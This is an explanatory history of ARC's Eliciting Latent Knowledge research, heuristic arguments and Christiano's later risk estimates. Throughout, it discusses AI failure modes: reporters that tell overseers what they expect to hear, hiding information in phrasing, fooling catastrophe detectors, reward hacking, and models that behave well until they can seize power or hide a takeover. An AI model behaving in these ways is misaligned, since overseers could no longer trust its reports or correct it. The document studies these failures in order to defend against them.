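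One way to separate the two reporters is to get labels from someone who knows more than the footage shows. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the scene. Suppose also that people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer considers flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer.

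But a better simulator could check all 100 flaws and match the operator's labels without using the predictor's knowledge. The simulator would still fail if a more capable AI attacked the camera using a fact about transistors that no human had discovered.

Amplification and debate were meant to close this kind of gap by using AI assistants to help people learn about the transistors. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that both methods worked and that the assistants described their findings as honestly as they could. They still found a counterexample, which depends on the resources needed to explain those findings.

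The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. The assistants have to reach the same knowledge through steps that people can follow, and that may take far more computation. For instance, a network that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. ARC wanted a competitive method, so it could not give the assistants unlimited computation. If they get only a reasonable amount, the predictor may know things that even a well-assisted overseer does not. A reporter can then get a perfect score by saying what the assisted overseer would believe.

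Christiano gave Filan the simpler example of the Eiffel Tower's height, which nobody can find by dividing the question into smaller ones, because somebody eventually has to look. Training puts many such facts into a network without necessarily teaching it how to find them again, so copies of the agent cannot reconstruct what the network learned if none of them can repeat the learning.

Christiano's earlier work led to ELK because amplification might not be enough. It can make the overseer better informed, but in the worst case the predictor still knows more, and the labels still reward agreement with the overseer. The argument shows only that this failure is possible. Some researchers hoped to avoid it by training only systems whose work people could follow with assistance, then using those systems to solve alignment. Amplification might also be enough if explanations turn out to be easy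 to produce.

Learning the prior seems to avoid the cost problem, because it searches for the best notes directly. But, as in the story about atoms, those notes might not mention diamonds at all. ARC called the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones *ontology identification*. Christiano and colleagues compared it to aliens giving us the code that runs our universe. People might recognize the parts that correspond to everyday objects much faster than they could have written the code, but ARC could not yet describe how they would know the matches were correct.

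### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If labels cannot separate the reporters, training might favour the translator for some other reason, such as simplicity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary. Training could therefore minimise

errors + *λ* × complexity,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Both reporters make no errors on the labelled scenes, so the simpler one wins.

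The penalty could fail because the simulator's complexity depends only on the person, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. A predictor that represents the world as molecules needs a longer translation than one that represents it as solid objects, and one that uses physical fields may need a longer one still. Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious limit to this growth. If the translator became more complex than the simulator, the penalty would select the simulator.

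They also considered penalizing computation. This could favor the translator, which can look up results that the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason through the scene as a person would. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, even looking up an answer may be slow, and the simulator could be faster if the training scenes require only easy human reasoning. They could not rule out that some set of training scenes would be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage, and they found this idea more promising than the earlier ones.

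Another idea was to compare the reporter's answers across scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene looks suspicious. However, the reporter might learn to give false answers that are consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth. They also thought that it might take less work than translation when the predictor is very large, but said that this argument was far from watertight.

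Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of progress within a year that would change ARC's picture of the problem. He and his colleagues believed a solution would make it much easier to design a reward that is safe to maximise, because people could then judge predicted futures by what would really happen in them. A system trained on those judgments might still behave well in training and seek power afterwards, but Christiano and his colleagues hoped the same techniques would help with that problem too.

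### The prize and its lessons

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals, while acknowledging in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the failures it had described might never come up in practice. It received 197 entries and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then looked for new counterexamples, which it described in *ELK prize results*.

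The most popular approach was to make another AI depend on the reporter's answers. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, in *ELK contest submission*, proposed a predictor that has to base its predictions on those answers. A human simulator should do badly because it discards much of the model's latent knowledge. But it could encode the missing information in its answers, for example by varying its phrasing. If developers removed such variations, it could still encode information in details that the footage leaves open, such as, in ARC's extreme example, what is happening on the far side of the moon.

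Sam Marks suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change gradually. For example, a robber might commit a series of thefts, putting a fake picture in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames, and no viewer can see it happen. The simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the theft has barely changed. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes the stored text slightly but changes its meaning greatly, so a correct translation would also have to jump.

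The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored ideas it had already considered. ARC admitted underestimating how much the proposals would overlap. The contest produced new perspectives and counterexamples, but no solution.

### Alexander and Soares

The writer Scott Alexander explained the problem to a wider audience in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He began with a language model that predicts seven years of bad luck when asked what happens if you break a mirror, but might call this a superstition if asked whether it is true. Training the model on answers marked right and wrong might only produce a human simulator.

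To explain another of ARC's ideas, he imagined an employer who suspects that a Chinese translator is making things up. The employer secretly plays a recording in Japanese or Klingon. If the translator produces an equally fluent translation, the earlier ones were probably made up too. Similarly, developers could change how the predictor represents the world and penalise a reporter that kept giving sensible answers. Christiano and colleagues had already found that a human simulator could pass this test by learning to recognise the original predictor and giving nonsensical answers when connected to any other.

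Nate Soares of MIRI raised a broader objection in July 2022. He expected AI systems to undergo a "sharp left turn", in which their abilities suddenly extend far beyond their training while their alignment does not. A reporter might therefore stop working just when people needed it most. He added that the new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Humans accumulated much of their technological knowledge through culture rather than genes, and an AI might likewise gain knowledge in ways that its training could not easily correct.

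Christiano replied that he often thought about such cases, including an AI that searches for hypotheses on its own. The reporter would have to follow that process as well, so he took the objection to mean that ELK might be unsolvable. He also pointed out that existing alignment methods fail in more basic ways, which he could describe concretely. Nobody had an example of a method that avoided those failures and then broke down at a sharp left turn. He accepted that Soares might find ARC's hopes too vague to discuss, and had much the same complaint about Soares's argument.

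However, Soares had identified a gap. ARC had only a rough hope for dealing with predictors that learn or search on their own, and had concentrated on matching concepts. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether that was 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

### Experiments and the next step

Other researchers began to look for latent knowledge in real language models. In December 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which uses a consistency check but no human labels. It gives a model a statement and its negation, and trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to assign them probabilities *p* and *q*. Training minimises

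(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term makes the probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the classifier from assigning each a probability of one half. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. But a statement and its negation can differ in properties other than truth. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that if the text included a character's opinion, the method could detect that opinion instead, a failure that resembles the human simulator problem.

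The same year, Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained "quirky" models that made systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. Simple classifiers could often recover the right answer from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. Because the researchers had created the errors, they knew the right answers and could measure how often the classifiers succeeded. Overseers could not do the same with a predictor that had information they lacked.

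By then, Christiano was pursuing a different use of consistency. He had told Filan in 2021 that he wanted to look at why a model's answers were consistent. If a model reports a dog whenever it reports barking, for example, the explanation might be a single connection in the network or a complicated coincidence in its inputs. Telling these apart requires some account of what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour. Late in 2022, the Alignment Research Center published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on an open problem it called central to its approach to ELK. The center then proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for a different reason than it did in training.

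## 2022–2026: heuristic arguments and estimates computed from a network's weights

In the vault example, Christiano had wanted a reporter that could give the diamond's location. Mechanistic anomaly detection would only warn people, but they would not have to translate the model's concepts into their own. The owner would first collect many cases in which the diamond was certainly safe and nobody had touched the camera. A program would then look for an explanation of why the model predicted footage of a diamond in those cases. When the AI proposed a new plan, the program would check whether the same explanation still accounted for the prediction. If the plan involved putting a picture in front of the lens, the model would still predict footage of a diamond, but for a different reason. The owner could reject the plan without knowing what that reason was.

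Such a program would have to distinguish a new reason from a harmless variation on an old one, like a change in the lighting. ARC began with the more basic problem of what counts as an explanation.

### Heuristic arguments

A mathematical proof would be the best kind of explanation, but large neural networks are too complicated for anyone to prove much about them. Mathematicians often make good estimates without proof. "Formalizing the presumption of independence" started from their habit of treating two events as unrelated until someone points out a connection. The chance that both happen is then the product of their separate chances. A heuristic argument combines such steps into an estimate that anyone can revise by pointing out something it omitted.

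One example is estimating how often *N* and *N* + 2 are both prime. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If whether *N* is prime were independent of whether *N* + 2 is, both would be prime for about one in 191 values of *N*. But a large prime is always odd, so *N* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to one in 127, and doing the same for larger primes brings it to about one in 145. Each step improves the estimate by accounting for more structure, though none proves anything about a particular pair.

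ARC wanted an algorithm that could do this for any precisely described calculation, including a neural network. It would take a list of heuristic arguments and return its best estimate, then update the estimate when someone added another argument. This would be useful only if the arguments existed, so ARC relied on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. If a calculation gives a result that is wildly unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there should be some reason for it, which someone could give in a better argument.

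### Catastrophes too rare to sample

By 2025 ARC had a second use for these estimates. A developer can build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from a team of AI systems that investigate whether a model's output is dangerous, then search for inputs that set off the detector and train the model to behave better on them. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published that November, describes two weaknesses in this plan. A model smarter than the detector might fool it. Even with a perfect detector, the usual way to measure how often catastrophes happen, running the model on random inputs and counting them, fails if they are very rare.

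Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three separate things are true of an output, and each is true once in a million times. If the three are independent, the chance of an alarm is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A developer would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one alarm by chance, which would take more than 30 years at a billion runs per second. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs in total, and perhaps fewer if they also understood what caused each event.

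This answer assumes that the three events are independent. If the first event always causes the other two, the true chance is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the answer above. A model that has learned to cause harm deliberately might link events in this way. A useful explanation must therefore include any such link, and ARC's method would be dangerous if it missed one.

This problem is called low-probability estimation. For ALBA, Christiano had relied on red teams to find the rare inputs that lead to disaster. With a good enough estimate, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster without finding an input that causes it.

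ARC expected that a full explanation of a neural network might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and that only an algorithm would read it. Most interpretability research, by contrast, aims to give a person a partial understanding of a network.

### The matching sampling principle

The early work on heuristic arguments had no clear measure of success. In 2025 ARC set the goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Averaging the network's output over 1/*ε*² random samples gives an expected squared error of *ε*² times the variance of the output. If the output is yes or no with equal probability, 10,000 samples (*ε* = 0.01) typically give an error of about half a percentage point.

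ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, concerns an estimator that receives a network's parameters and an explanation of their structure. The explanation can be at most a fixed multiple of the size of the network. In its first form, the principle states that for every network of a given design, some explanation allows the estimator to meet two bounds:

- time ≤ a constant × (1/*ε*²) × the time needed to run the network once
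- (estimate − true average)² ≤ *ε*² × the variance of the network's output

The estimator must also be mechanistic, which ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, its estimates must never rely on the assumption that the network behaves on unseen inputs as it did on those already tried. Suppose a network takes 20 bits of input, and a simple heuristic argument suggests an average output of zero, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tried, out of roughly one million possible. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would count the 100 known outputs, keep its estimate of zero for the rest, and get about 0.0001. This seems unreasonable if the network always outputs 1, but ARC believes that there would then be a short explanation of why, which the estimator should have been given.

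This rule exists because a model might be deceptive. A model that behaves well only until it has a chance to seize power would pass every test that didn't offer that chance, and estimating its behavior by sampling means assuming those tests are representative.

An estimator might still match sampling under this restriction if it is given an explanation of a network's structure. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, when a simple argument predicts 50 percent. Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same inputs, in which case an explanation can describe the resulting correlation. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. Once the explanation has identified those ten bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases. ARC hoped that a method able to match sampling on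 every network would do far better on trained ones, since they contain more structure.

In the first form, the explanation could simply state the right answer. ARC prevented this by adding a second input, *c*, and requiring estimates to be accurate on average over random values of *c*, because an explanation of limited size cannot list the answer for every value of *c*.

To use the explanation in practice, someone would also have to find it. ARC therefore proposed a stronger version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, and takes no longer than the training does. ARC described this alignment tax of 100 percent as small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. A doubling is well below the tenfold slowdown that Christiano had called almost fatal, but still far above the negligible overhead he had originally asked for.

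### A result for random networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, based on work Christiano took part in, reports the clearest success so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, replaces any negative sums with zero, and passes the results on. The researchers gave the networks random weights and estimated their average output on inputs drawn from a bell curve.

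Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the distribution of values in each layer from that of the layer before, without ever running the network. For example, if the sum entering a unit follows a standard bell curve and the unit changes negative values to zero, calculus gives an average output of about 0.399. In a whole network, the values in a layer also depend on one another and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The algorithm tracks these effects with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and variance and then describes finer details of the distribution's shape. ARC introduced this method, cumulant propagation, in 2022, but discovered the details needed for high accuracy only after it set out to beat sampling.

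For a network of width *n*, meaning *n* units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach an error of *ε*. The new algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*², which is faster by a factor of *n*. This holds when the number of layers is fixed, the error is suitably small and the network is wide enough. To see whether it helped at realistic sizes, the researchers tested networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. Their best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes achieved the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

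The advantage was even greater for rare events. A developer would normally learn almost nothing from a million samples about an event that happens once in 100 million runs. For events that rare relative to the computing budget, the algorithm sometimes estimated the probability to within 30 percent. The researchers also trained one small network to imitate another by minimising an estimated error, without sampling any inputs. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

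The algorithm often took more wall-clock time than sampling because nobody had optimised it for the hardware, and it works less well with additional layers. More fundamentally, it works only on untrained networks, whose weights are random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC compared the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the advice after each step of training, which ARC expected to be much harder.

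ARC had also made some progress on trained networks with two layers. But Christiano said in 2026 that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the ones in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny test models, would be "a huge milestone". One of these models has 432 parameters, whereas the largest language models have trillions.

### Obstacles

In a series of posts in 2025, David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, examined several obstacles to its plans, including the difficulty of finding explanations and estimating low probabilities. In June 2026, Mike Winer of ARC, speaking for himself, wrote that the agenda had since changed a good deal, and that neither these posts nor an earlier overview by his colleague Jacob Hilton covered much of what was now central.

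Finding explanations remained the main difficulty. Winer's best guess was that an explanation should be a kind of compression, a short description of a process that would typically produce weights like the network's. For instance, the game-playing system AlphaZero could in principle be reproduced from the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a list of random numbers. But running that description means repeating the training, so a useful explanation might also need longer programs that run faster. Winer admitted that ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and said that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

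Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that such explanations can always be found. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights hid an algorithm in this way, studying the finished weights would not reveal it. ARC proposes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. This is reasonable, because someone who watches a program being scrambled can still know what it does, but ARC has not yet shown that it can recognise structure as it forms during training.

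Real data raises another difficulty, because no one can deduce from a network's weights facts such as how many users will ask for help with homework. Winer was willing to learn such facts by sampling. He reasoned that training has shaped a model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but has not shaped the rest of the world that way. ARC had spent little time on this problem, or on deciding what behaviour the finished system should reward.

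Anomaly detection, the original reason for this work, was by then "mostly on the back burner". Winer thought it would solve both deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. But nobody had stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he could not explain how it would work.

Better estimates of a network's behavior do not by themselves solve the ELK problem. Christiano acknowledged this when a reader asked what ARC could learn about an AI that plays chess. He said that no explanation would ever include a statement that the model was not trying to win, but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where it was not trying. Similarly, developers could estimate how likely an investigation was to find something horribly wrong. That estimate would jump if the model began to take over, unless the model could hide the takeover from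 the investigators. Better estimates can show how often a detector will raise an alarm, but they do not enable it to detect a fake diamond. Christiano still hoped to solve that problem by defining the diamond as whatever causes the patterns people observe, though he had only part of an account of how this would work.

### Christiano's return to ARC

Christiano had left ARC for the US government, where he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He returned to ARC as executive director in summer 2026 but continued to advise the center one day a week. Hilton stayed on as vice president of research.

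He gave his reasons in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Developers can penalise bad behaviour wherever they detect it, but this may also train a model to avoid detection. He estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. He supported research on shaping how models generalise, preventing harmful actions, and detecting misalignment, but thought much of it could fail together. If it did, society might gain months or years by slowing down, and he wanted a different approach to be ready by then. He considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

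The plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. When simulated billiard balls gather on one side of a table, or a search algorithm succeeds far more often than expected, people have eventually worked out why in essentially every case. Nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve a type of maths problem, but Christiano thinks such a model differs from these cases only in being more complex. He thinks this first bet is very likely to be right.

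The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent, which finds far more complicated patterns, can also find their explanations. He put the odds at "less than 50-50". The history of mathematics is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about networks with trillions of parameters, and little evidence about how much more work an explanation takes as a network grows.

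Overall, he gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits, he estimated that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He thought few other projects offered as much. He also liked that the plan was specific enough that failure would be visible. If it was going to fail, he saw a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

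Christiano thought his 2016 post on prosaic AI alignment described the AI of 2026 well, but he now believed it had focused too much on inventing methods and that he had underrated scientific understanding. He said the large majority of alignment work should aim at understanding, with a little effort reserved for the most promising new methods, such as ARC's.

One reader was confused by the figure of 20 to 30 percent, because it implied a 70 to 80 percent chance that existing methods would keep working, yet Christiano had written that modern systems are not aligned. Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. He thought that even if the methods could work in principle, developers might well apply them too carelessly to prevent a takeover. The reader replied that most so-called alignment techniques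 were just more reinforcement learning, and saw no deployed technique with a chance of scaling further. Christiano counted adjustments to reinforcement learning as a technique and was more optimistic than the reader that they would help, but neither pursued the point.

Another objection was that alignment depends on what people want and on the situation, so information about a network's computation cannot alone settle whether it is aligned. This is right about the choice of goals, which ARC has barely addressed, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower aim of finding out whether a model will do something that people have already ruled out.

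### The OpenAI board and the risk estimates of late 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the foundation's safety and security committee. According to the foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as joining it. In his government role, he recuses himself from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

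Two months later, in *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Christiano how likely AI was to take over within a year. Speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. Without a slowdown, he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which could be before ARC knew whether its bet had failed.

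Christiano argued that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. Without that protection, a company that saw its systems going wrong might be unable to slow down, because a rival could steal them and carry on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

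As Patel summarised his view, fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution while rapidly improving their successors.
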